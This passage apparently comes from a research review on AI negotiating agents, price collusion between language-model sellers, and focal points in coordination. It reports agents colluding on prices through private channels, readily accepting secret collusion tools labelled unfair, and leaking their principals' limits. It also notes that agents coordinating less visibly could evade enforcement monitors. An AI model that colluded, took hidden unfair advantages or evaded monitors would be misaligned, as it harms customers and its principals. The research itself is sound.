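Some models give away a lot before the other side has said anything. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game, splitting a sum of money. People usually offer a little over 40%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, offered 67.9% on average and Mistral 7B offered 62.3%, while GPT-5 mini offered 7.5%.

These offers were far higher than necessary. Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept. Llama 3.2's average answer was 36%, so it was offering nearly twice its own stated minimum.

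The larger Llama 3.3 70B averaged an ordinary-looking 44%, but the result depended heavily on the role the prompt gave it. The figure was about 92% when the prompt told the model that it was splitting ten dollars with another AI on its own behalf, and about 20% when the prompt asked it to advise a human facing an AI. Both figures are estimates from a regression that averages over some other differences in the prompts. A company that tested this model in one role would learn little about how it behaves in the other.

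The game allows only one offer, so it can't show whether an agent concedes over time. The models also had to choose how much to propose without being told that the goal was to earn as much as possible. When given that goal, GPT-5.1 sellers in the previous section's ultimatum games could keep nearly everything. The very generous offers in Araujo and Uhlig's study came from small or older models with an unclear goal.

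### When one side has the better agent

Project Deal shows what a weaker agent can cost people trading real belongings. Anthropic ran the marketplace four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of the runs, including the one whose deals the employees carried out. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller and weaker model. The employees didn't know about the difference.

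Many items sold in more than one run, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

Part of this gap comes from opening prices rather than concessions. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and letting interested buyers bid it up. Haiku asked for $40, then let a buyer talk it down to $35. Most of Haiku's shortfall came from its lower opening price, and only $5 came from conceding afterwards.

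The employees with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where four means fair to both sides, employees rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. People can't judge a price well if they never see what another agent would have got, so customer complaints are unlikely to reveal this problem.

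### Lowball offers and stonewalling

The opponents so far mostly bargained in good faith, but Liu (2026) adds pressure in *Faithful Delegates?*. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent negotiates for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. The person sets a limit, shares some private facts and requires the agent to ask before taking certain steps. A program plays the other side.

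Each situation comes in seven versions that differ only in the opponent's tactics. In the lowball version, the opponent starts with a very poor offer and improves it slowly. In the stonewalling version, a company's representative falsely claims that an offer is final and that nobody more senior can review it. A private individual who stonewalls is also bluffing, and gives in after two firm refusals.

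Liu counts a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaking the principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. Across 17 open-weight models, the average rate of faithful success was 38% against a cooperative opponent. The rate was 7 percentage points lower when the opponent lowballed and 9 points lower when it stonewalled. When a company stonewalled, the agents asked for a more senior review in only 56% of cases, though one was always available.

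Gains are clearer evidence of premature concession than a drop in faithful success, because an agent can also fail by leaking a secret or reaching no deal. On a scale where zero is the principal's limit and one is the best result a faithful agent could get, the best model averaged 0.32, while a careful rule-based program averaged 0.70. Liu wrote that program with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked, so 0.70 is a high target, but the gap is still large.

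Much of the loss came from what the agents said. In one case, an agent for an internet customer asked for a $165 credit and, in the same message, threatened a formal complaint unless the company agreed to at least $145. The agent had conceded $20 before the company asked for anything. The company then offered $145, and they settled at that amount. Models revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

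To measure how much a model loses by revealing its limit, Liu edited the first messages of two models to include a sentence stating it. In cases where the model reached a deal both with and without the added sentence, and had not revealed its limit without it, the gain fell by 0.30 for one model and 0.32 for the other. The careful program's gain fell from 0.70 to zero. These figures are close to a worst case, because Liu's opponent always exploits a limit it learns, which today's language models often fail to do.

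### Why do agents give way?

Researchers usually suspect that training makes models concede early. Developers train chat models on human ratings of their answers, and raters tend to like answers that are helpful and agreeable. Qian and colleagues suggest that this teaches models to avoid friction, and Araujo and Uhlig make a similar argument. The models' explanations in the ultimatum game fit this idea, since many described rejection as the main danger. Mistral once advised keeping one dollar and giving away nine to be sure of getting something. But a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and neither study compared the same model before and after this training.

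TERMS-Bench offers better evidence that friendly or forceful language sways agents. Some versions of its opponent give honest hints about their temperament in their messages, which should help the agent. Yet all 13 models kept less of the gains against these opponents than against matching ones that hid such hints. The drop was between one and seven percentage points and was statistically significant for nine models. When Zhang and colleagues removed the opponent's messages and left only the prices, Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each kept 4 percentage points more. They conclude that warm messages draw out concessions and that hostile ones disrupt the agents' bargaining.

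Liu's results seem to conflict with this finding, since false deadlines and invented rules hardly changed the rate of faithful success. But faithful success only measures whether the agent stayed within its instructions, which it can do while accepting a slightly worse price. The two findings are compatible if the other side's words mostly worsen the agent's price by a few points.

Agreeableness can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed habit of generosity would not make Llama 3.3 offer 92% in one role and 20% in another. Another possible cause is that agents learn about the other side but don't use what they learn. In TERMS-Bench, Grok 4.20 made the most accurate guesses about its opponent but captured only 60.6% of the gains, which put it in the lower half of the ranking.

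Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving agents more information in stages. They first measured how far each model fell short of the best strategy calculated from the opponent's true limit, urgency and temperament. Then they gave each model the exact probabilities that a perfect statistician would assign to these things. This closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Finally, they told each model the true values. Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 matched the best strategy, while Opus 4.6 still had 29% of its gap left. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved, even when told exactly what the opponent would accept.

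For GPT-4o-mini, then, the problem is clearly a failure to turn knowledge into strategy. The case is weaker for the stronger models, which did well once they knew the opponent's limit. Nobody can bargain as well without that number as with it, so some of what looks like weak bargaining is just a result of not knowing it. Still, Opus 4.7 should have gained more from good probabilities than 1% of the gap.

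Poor planning also contributes, especially when agents make a series of trades. In the chip game, an agent that gives away its chips early can't use them later. Feng and colleagues found agents that made reasonable-looking moves throughout but never invested early enough to do well at the end. Some agents also misjudged what things were worth. GPT-4o-mini once traded three units of industrial goods, worth 3 in total, for one ship worth 1, and described the trade as highly favourable. Advice to bargain harder wouldn't help an agent that mistakes a large concession for a good trade.

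### Does greater capability fix it?

Better models usually concede less. Opus 4.5 beat Haiku 4.5 in Project Deal, GPT-5.5 kept 7.6 points more than GPT-5.4 in TERMS-Bench, and the strongest models generally earned most in SidConArena. But the relationship is loose. Claude Opus 4.7 kept slightly less than Opus 4.6, and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open-weight model, kept 3 points more than GPT-5.5. In Liu's benchmark, larger models within the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families tended to do better, but none of the trends was statistically significant.

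None of these studies includes the newest models. In the previous section's trading experiments, two of them, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5, tended to demand more once they knew the other side's values. This suggests that a company's upgraded agent may push too hard instead of conceding too early, but the experiments differ too much to establish a trend.

In Project Deal, employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices to begin with. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Qian and colleagues had a model draft several proposals and choose the best, but found no substantial improvement.

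Liu tried two sets of instructions on Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the agent's duties made no significant difference. A stricter set made the agent more cautious, and it committed fewer breaches by making fewer deals. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 points.

Training an agent to bargain changes its behaviour more, but the direction of the change depends on the training market. The freight programs in the previous section show this clearly, although they were not language models. The carrier trained among rivals would seem to concede far too easily in a one-to-one test, yet it earned almost as much overall as the carrier trained to hold out for a good price.

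## When does agreement between agents become collusion?

The measures used so far count only the gains of parties with an agent in the talks, but many deals also affect other people. If two shops agree on a price, their customers have to pay it. The better the shops' agents are at reaching efficient deals, the worse off those customers may be.

### A perfect deal for the sellers

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them 10 dollars. Every week 100 customers want one, of whom 60 would pay up to 20 dollars and 40 up to 13. Prices are in whole dollars, and customers go to the cheaper shop or split evenly if the prices match. If the shops compete, they undercut each other until the price reaches 11. If their agents agree on 20, fewer people buy but the shops earn far more.

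| Price | Shops' joint profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100 | 620 | 720 |
| 20 | 600 | 0 | 600 |

If competition is the disagreement outcome, each shop gains 250 a week from the agreement. No other price gives the two shops a higher total gain, Nash product or minimum gain, so an experimenter who scored only the shops would give their agents the highest possible score. But the customers lose 620, 120 more than the shops gain together, because 40 people who would have paid 13 for a lamp that costs 10 no longer buy one. If the customers' gains counted too, the total would be highest at any price from 10 to 13. Anyone who builds a mediator must also choose whose gains to count.

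Harm to outsiders is central to collusion, but harm alone doesn't make an agreement collusive. If two carriers share trucks to cut their costs, a third carrier may lose business while shippers pay less. Most people would call that cooperation. The shops' agreement saves no costs and creates nothing new, so their extra profit comes entirely from their customers.

Researchers define collusion differently. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) define it as some participants coordinating to gain at the expense of the others. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), collusion requires both coordination and prices above the competitive level. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) add a stricter condition from economics, that the colluding firms must be ready to punish one that cheats.

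Collusion is explicit when sellers tell each other what they intend to do and agree on it. It is tacit when they reach a similar result without discussing it, for example by watching and matching each other's prices. Customers pay the same either way, but competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover tacit collusion.

Both kinds have to survive the temptation to cheat. A shop that cuts its price from 20 to 19 sells to all 60 customers and earns 540 that week instead of 300. If the other shop responds by going back to 11 for good, the cheat then loses 250 every week. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, calculate how patient sellers must be for this threat to work:

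$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{\pi_{\text{cheat}} - \pi_{\text{collude}}}{(\pi_{\text{cheat}} - \pi_{\text{collude}}) + \rho\,(\pi_{\text{collude}} - \pi_{\text{compete}})}$$

The $\pi$ terms are one week's profits, and $\rho$ is the chance that the rival notices the cut. A seller will resist cheating only if a dollar of next week's profit is worth at least $\bar{\delta}$ to the seller today. For the lamp shops, $\bar{\delta}$ is 49 cents if the rival always notices and 79 cents if the chance of noticing is only one in four. Collusion should therefore be harder when one seller cares little about the future or can't see the other's prices.

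### Agents that set prices

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed early on that language model agents could quickly reach prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Small changes in the prompt's wording greatly affected how high those prices went.

Newer models do this too. In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". The agents' messages leave little doubt that this was explicit collusion.

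Without the private channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone is weaker evidence, because the two lamp shops also charge the same price when they compete. The distinction depends on how high the shared price is and what happens when somebody undercuts it, and Anthropic reports neither.

Keppo and colleagues do report prices, from games in which agents sell similar products for up to 1,000 rounds. Each agent sees its own past prices, sales and profits, and usually its rival's past prices, but not the formula that determines demand. A game ends early if the prices stay within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. The competitive price for two sellers is about $1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about $1.92.

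The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs of each set-up. Keppo and colleagues repeated some of them with GPT-5 mini, with five runs each. They prompted patient agents to value future profits and short-sighted agents to consider only the current round. Percentages are relative to $1.47.

| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
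| Two patient agents | $1.80 (+22%) | $2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 (+10%) | $2.00 (+36%) |
| Two patient, one can't see its rival's prices | $1.58 (+7%) | $2.09 (+42%) |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 (0%) | $1.05 (−29%) |

The differences in patience and information lowered prices, as the theory predicts. In one DeepSeek game, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own at $1.60 and didn't respond to attempts to raise prices, so the better-informed agent settled at $1.55. But "fragile" describes the DeepSeek results better than the GPT-5 mini results, where customers still paid at least 36% more than the competitive price.

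GPT-5 mini's prices also don't look like those a careful cartel would set. The patient pair charged customers $2.31, well above the monopoly price of $1.92. By the market's demand formula, this raised each seller's profit only about 7% above the competitive level, while the monopoly price would have raised it about 51%.

Differences between the agents had mixed effects. A 32-billion-parameter model paired with a 14-billion-parameter one still reached prices 21% above the competitive level, although it took 458 rounds on average instead of 195. When a language model was paired with a simpler Q-learning program, which learns prices by trial and error, prices stayed within 2% to 8% of the competitive level and the two never settled.

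Keppo and colleagues also conclude that having more sellers breaks up collusion, because the markup fell from 22% with two sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they measured all three markups against the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as sellers are added. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers in the same market. The four-seller price of $1.63 is about 23% above that, which is much the same markup as with two sellers. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, but the same formula gives them a competitive price of about $1.31, which makes their markup roughly 15%.

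### Does mixing models protect customers?

Lee tested small models from four companies in four-seller markets without communication. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek's Flash model 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none of it, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level.

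Mixing the models did not reduce collusion overall. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and markets that included it were more collusive than the single-model markets for the same models. Markets that included Claude, which cut its prices after its rivals did, were less collusive. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

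Raising the price was also a poor way for Gemini to make money. The other sellers charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. A principal's agent could therefore help raise everyone's prices while earning less than its competitors.

### Would anyone punish a cheat?

Gemini's weak response raises the question of whether it counts as punishment. Tran and Yu test for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and comparing its rival's next moves in the two versions. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut also drops to 1.63. A rival that only wants the best profit this round will also lower its price, by 29% to 44% of the cut, so only a larger response can count as punishment.

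Of the nine prompted language models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 passed this test. It matched the cuts almost exactly, though only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Other models kept prices high because of rules of thumb, such as settling on particular numbers regardless of the currency unit. An untrained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters charged so far above the monopoly price that it earned 13% of the competitive profit.

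Tran and Yu then trained copies of this small model against different rivals. A copy trained against a rival that always matched its last price learned to keep its price high. A copy trained against a rival that undercut it learned to match price cuts. Both kinds earned cartel-like profits when a copy played against itself, so profits alone would not have shown which kind punished cheating. Only the second kind did, and only in four of nine training runs.

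Keppo and colleagues quote agents that wrote about wanting to avoid a price war, and Fish and colleagues identify the same concern as a cause of high prices. But Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one, which weakens the evidence from agents' written reasoning.

Keppo and colleagues argue that the agents' reasoning hardly matters because high prices hurt customers whatever causes them. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding members' prices from one another may break up a cartel that depends on punishment, but it will do little when prices are high because an agent misjudges its market and ignores its rivals.

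### Paying less for shared capacity

Buyers can also collude, which lowers the seller's revenue. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the capacity equal to its share of the total bids. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2, both bid 0.5 under competition. Each gets half the capacity, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5.

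If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half the capacity but now keeps 0.9, while the network operator receives 0.2 instead of 1.0. The agents use the capacity no better than before, so their combined gain of 0.8 is the operator's loss. Yao and colleagues call the low-bid result the social optimum, but only because they leave the operator's income out of the total.

Their agents did move towards low bids, but the prompt had practically told them how. They were told that everyone would save money by bidding less, that a very low bid could serve as a signal, and that they should punish a rival that took advantage. The agents could therefore carry out a collusive plan, but this doesn't show that they would come up with one. Agents told to consider only the current round ended up making the competitive bids. When the prompt covered several rounds but gave no such advice, agents changed their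 moves slowly and the result depended on where they started.

The second game was a Cournot game, in which agents choose quantities and, here, each pays a price per unit equal to the total quantity taken. Two agents that valued each unit at 15 started at the competitive level of 5 units each, at a price of 10. One cut back to 4 and the other followed. By the fifth round both took 3.75, which lowered the price to 7.5 and raised each agent's gain from 25 to about 28.

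When Yao and colleagues forced one agent to take more, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the first had cut back sharply. Cooperation weakened as the game neared its end. It also failed in larger groups where agents saw only the total of everyone's choices, which is enough for an agent to calculate its own payoff but not to tell who stopped cooperating.

### An unfair advantage on offer

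Zeng and Rudzicz directly offered agents a way to collude in a bluffing game and a game about a shared orchard. An agent could accept a secret channel or secret strategic advice to share with one other player. In the usual version of the offer, the researchers told the agent that the tool was unfair to everyone else. The tool worked only if both partners agreed to use it.

Ten of twelve models accepted a secret collusion tool described as unfair at least 98% of the time. The other two refused it, but often accepted the same tool when a neutral description left out the unfairness. In games with four of the smaller models, the secret partners scored much higher than the other players. Games that reward winning may encourage acceptance, and some models accepted the advice much less often without an instruction to maximise their score. Still, an agent that refuses a collusive arrangement when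 it is honestly described may accept one that isn't, so a company can't rely on that refusal.

### Can a mediator organise a cartel?

Competitors can coordinate without speaking to each other if they all take advice from the same source. *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) describes how this can happen when a company recommends prices to several competing clients. The company is the hub and its clients are the spokes.

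A cartel has to agree on prices, watch for cheating and punish it, and Harrington argues that a pricing adviser is well placed to do all three. A manufacturer can partly coordinate shops by publishing a suggested retail price, but an adviser can do better by changing its recommendations as demand changes. It also receives its clients' actual prices, so it can see who departs from its recommendations and threaten to withdraw its service.

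A shared language model mediator could have the same powers, even without any intention to fix prices. If its instructions were to maximise the two lamp shops' total gains, it should propose 20 dollars. A mediator that acts for its clients could go further, because the clients would not have to choose whether to follow its advice. *Diversification in the Internet Economy* (2007) analyses this possibility in search advertising, where a mediator that bids for several advertisers can alter their bids before they reach the search engine, raise the advertisers' payoffs and keep a share of the gain.

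No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model mediator makes collusion easier or measured how much its deals harm outsiders. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), mediation raised the utility of agents in a simulated marketplace by 29% compared with communication alone. This result doesn't show whether the agents' gain harmed anyone outside the market.

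The evidence on published reference prices and other focal points is also indirect. The public listings board in Anthropic's game, the visible price histories in Keppo and colleagues' markets, and Gemini's high opening prices in Lee's markets all suggest that agents coordinate more easily when they can see a common number. A published reference price could help sellers coordinate in the same way, but it could also help buyers recognise a bad offer. None of these experiments compares the two effects.

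Courts are already dealing with the human version of this problem. In July 2026, a US appeals court let guests pursue a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room prices through a shared pricing program called Rainmaker, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026). The guests say the hotels supplied private data and followed the program's recommendations up to 90% of the time. The court found the claim plausible but did not find that the hotels broke the law.

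### Rules that might prevent it

Proving such a case is difficult because discussing prices with clients is a pricing adviser's normal job. Harrington suggests checking whether the prices that the adviser's clients charge rise with the share of competitors using the service. They should rise if there is an agreement, while average prices should stay about the same if there isn't. Regulators could apply this test to a shared mediator without interpreting its reasoning.

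They could also restrict what the adviser knows. Keppo and colleagues see their data-access results as support for the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, a company that recommends apartment rents. The settlement targeted RealPage's use of competitors' private information. But their GPT-5 mini agents kept prices 42% above the competitive level even when one agent couldn't see the other's past prices, so limiting data may reduce the problem without eliminating it. Requiring competitors to use different advisers may not solve it either. *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* argues that prices can rise together when sellers use several competing pricing services, and Lee's mixed markets give some reason to take that seriously.

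The simplest rule is to tell agents not to collude, but the evidence conflicts on whether this works. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, this instruction cut the price charged by two patient GPT-5 mini agents from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above their cost of $1.00. This protected customers but left almost no profit, so a company would have little reason to use the instruction voluntarily.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found no reliable benefit from a written ban. They studied pairs of firms that sell several products and can collude by each leaving a product to the other. Their experiments also included GPT-5 mini, so the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The games and the wording of the bans also differed.

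Enforcement worked much better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published a set of rules and penalties, then had one program check market results for signs of coordination and another apply the penalties. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. The penalties and the measure of success both relied on visible market patterns, so agents that coordinated less visibly could have avoided the penalties and gone uncounted.

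## What makes one division stand out, and do models see it?

In the sale with limits of 40 and 100, both sides prefer any price between those limits to no deal. If each side expects the other to insist on 70, neither gains by asking for something else. But the same is true of 60 or 85, so the limits alone don't determine where the agents will settle. The agents need some other reason to expect the same price.

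In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described two army commanders who want to stop their advance without a battle but can't talk to each other. If a river runs between the armies, each can guess that the other will stop there, because nothing else on the map stands out as much. The river is a focal point, even if it leaves one commander with less land. Schelling thought that this commander would have to accept it anyway, because he would have no reason to expect the other to stop anywhere else.

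Talking doesn't remove the problem if the talks have a deadline. Just before the deadline, each side has to make a last choice with no time for a reply. If both sides know which deal would stand out at that moment, they have reason to expect the same deal earlier in the talks.

Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, note that a deal can stand out because of what it pays, as an equal split does, or because of a label unrelated to the payoffs. Labels make for cleaner experiments because people who choose an equal split may simply like equality, while hardly anyone cares whether an option is called X or Y.

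### Two splits that both look equal

Which equal split becomes a focal point depends on what the parties are counting. Alvin Roth, Michael Malouf and Keith Murnighan explored this in experiments around 1980. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own cash prize. If the players failed to agree in time, both got nothing.

Suppose A's prize is 20 dollars and B's is 5. Fifty tickets each would give them equal chances of winning, but A would win 10 dollars on average and B only 2.50. Giving A 20 tickets and B 80 would equalise their average winnings at 4 dollars each.

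Nash's solution is the 50:50 split, whatever the prizes are. Each player either wins one prize or doesn't, so each player's gain can be measured by the chance of winning. Nash's solution maximizes the product of these gains. If A's chance is $p$, the product is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. Learning the size of the other player's prize should therefore make no difference.

What players knew about the prizes made a large difference. According to Isoni and colleagues, the 50:50 split was particularly common when players knew only their own prizes. When both knew both prizes, agreements often equalised the expected money instead. In a later experiment that varied who knew what, the result depended mainly on what the player with the smaller prize knew. Agreements tended towards equal money if that player knew both prizes and towards 50:50 otherwise. Whoever decides what two bargainers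 learn about each other may therefore also decide which equal split they notice.

### Will people follow a cue that costs them money?

Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested how labels affect coordination in 2008. Two people who couldn't communicate each chose X or Y, and earned money only if their choices matched. When a match paid both players 5 dollars, 76% chose X, so two players paired at random would match 64% of the time. The researchers then made one option pay the first player slightly more and the other pay the second player slightly more.

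| Payoffs from a match | Chose X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

When the players' payoffs differed by only ten cents, the label no longer helped them coordinate, and they would have done better by tossing coins. Mismatches arose at ten cents because the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did, and at the larger differences because most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more.

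Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui got more favourable results in 2013. When their players claimed discs on a table without talking, they tended to choose the nearest ones, which helped them avoid clashes even when one player got more than the other. Unlike the letter X, a disc's position on the table seems to suggest who should have it.

Cues about the players can also help them coordinate. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players could coordinate on an outcome that gave one of them 600 points and the other 200, or on the reverse. They reached the outcome the first player preferred 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when the first player moved first, although the second player couldn't see the move, and to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message. These cues helped the pair agree, but they also determined who got more points.

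Real negotiations show traces of focal points too. In *Focal points and bargaining in housing markets*, Pope, Pope and Sydnor (2015) found that negotiated US house prices bunch at round numbers, especially multiples of $50,000. Convenience and list prices didn't easily explain the pattern.

### Can models guess the obvious answer?

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Some participants just picked an answer, some guessed what a partner would pick, and some tried to choose the same answer as a partner.

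The study measures success with the coordination index, the chance that two answers drawn at random from a group are the same. If $m_j$ of the $n$ answers in a group choose option $j$, and there are $m$ options, the index is

$$CI = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose ten people answer the question above. Six choose Saturday night, and the other four options get one vote each. The index is then $(6 \times 5)/(10 \times 9)$, or one third. To compare questions with different numbers of options, Aharon and colleagues multiply the index by $m$, which gives 1.67 here. Random answers would score about 1 and unanimous ones 5.

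Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in different orders. These are the average normalised scores for people and for the large models in two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen:

| City and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
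| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models did about as well as people or better when trying to match. But the Llama models also matched more often when just picking than people did when trying to match, so much of their success must come from giving similar answers in the first place. Seven models pooled from three families stayed competitive with people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

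The models and people also focused on different features. People chose Saturday night by a wide margin, while the models split between two answers. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. In Nottingham, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B strongly favoured central options, those with the other options arranged symmetrically around them, whereas people used a wider range of cues. A similar tendency in bargaining could draw agents towards the middle, whether or not it is a good deal.

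Raising GPT-oss's reasoning level from low to medium or high didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, although the order was random.

A prompt about culture helped more. It told the model that it and its human partner were both from Nottingham, and that it should think about what the two of them would like. Llama's score for matching in Nottingham rose from 2.50 to 2.66, and Qwen's in Amsterdam from 1.92 to 2.80. On the question about days of the week, models now chose Saturday night almost every time.

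But a model that agrees with other models may still disagree with people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with human ones in Nottingham, the matching score was 0.87 lower than for people alone. The culture prompt reduced the gap to 0.49.

### Dividing discs on a board

Nobody in those questions had a reason to prefer one match over another. The Bargaining Table adds a conflict. Two players, blue and orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to blue or orange. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

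In one game the discs are worth 3, 3, 3, 1 and 2. The first two lie nearer to the blue square and the rest nearer to the orange square. If both players assign each disc to the nearer square, each earns 6. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4. There are 32 ways to assign the five discs, and any of them is stable once both players expect it, because claiming a disc that the other player also claims only brings a penalty. The players can use distance to choose one of them.

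Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss-120B play ten such games against choices students made in an earlier study. The table gives total payoffs across the ten games when different players take the blue side.

| Blue player | Blue's payoff | Student's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Program that assigns each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
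| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

The model wasted less than the students did, but a one-line rule about distance did better. The model's principal would have earned the most from the program that claims every disc, because the students couldn't see the model's choices and had left it many of the discs. If both sides used that program, each would lose 20.8.

A larger model mainly helped the other side. With no extra instructions, the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-oss both earned 28.5, but the students got 18.8 against the smaller model and 32.0 against the larger one. Telling the larger model to maximise its own payoff lowered its earnings slightly, to 27.3. These results show that a model can use a spatial cue when interests partly conflict, but every opponent was human, so they don't show how two language model agents would divide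 the discs.

### Agreeing on who should give way

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, November 2026) paired models with each other but gave them a common goal. Between two and six simulated robots had to reach different destinations on a grid as quickly as possible. A separate copy of the same model made each robot's choices. The copies ranked the destinations and exchanged their rankings once. If two robots wanted the same place, each copy privately named the robot that should have it.

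Suppose robot 1 is three steps from destination G and five from H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. Both prefer G. The team finishes in eight steps if robot 1 takes G and in five if robot 2 does. Each copy received a prompt listing these step counts and stating that identical models were making the other choices.

Seven models faced 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots. Five models agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and Google's Gemma 4 12B agreed 99.0% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B agreed only 60.6% of the time, not far above the 50% chance that two coin tosses match.

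A more useful comparison is with an obvious fixed rule that always favours the robot with the lowest number. This rule produces agreement every time but ignores the effect on the other robots. For all seven models, teams starting from the same rankings finished sooner on average with the model's choices than with the rule. Gemma 4 12B teams averaged 13.78 steps with the model's choices and 14.06 with the rule, while the best possible assignment averaged 13.17.

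The copies may not have needed focal points. They had the same cost information and the same goal, so each could calculate the best answer and predict that the other would do the same. Two agents with different principals would often calculate different answers.

### Shared salience or mere similarity?

Identical agents can also agree without trying to. In the Anthropic project mentioned earlier, 18 of 30 agents named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". By the formula above, two agents picked at random would have chosen the same name at least 35% of the time. Nobody had rewarded them for matching, and branches are easier to manage if their names differ. In a separate writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

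This looks like similarity rather than Schelling's kind of reasoning, which requires each agent to consider what the other expects. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 301 people and 16 models open questions such as "name any city in the world". Some participants could give any answer, some had to match a partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers matched.

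| Pair | Any answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
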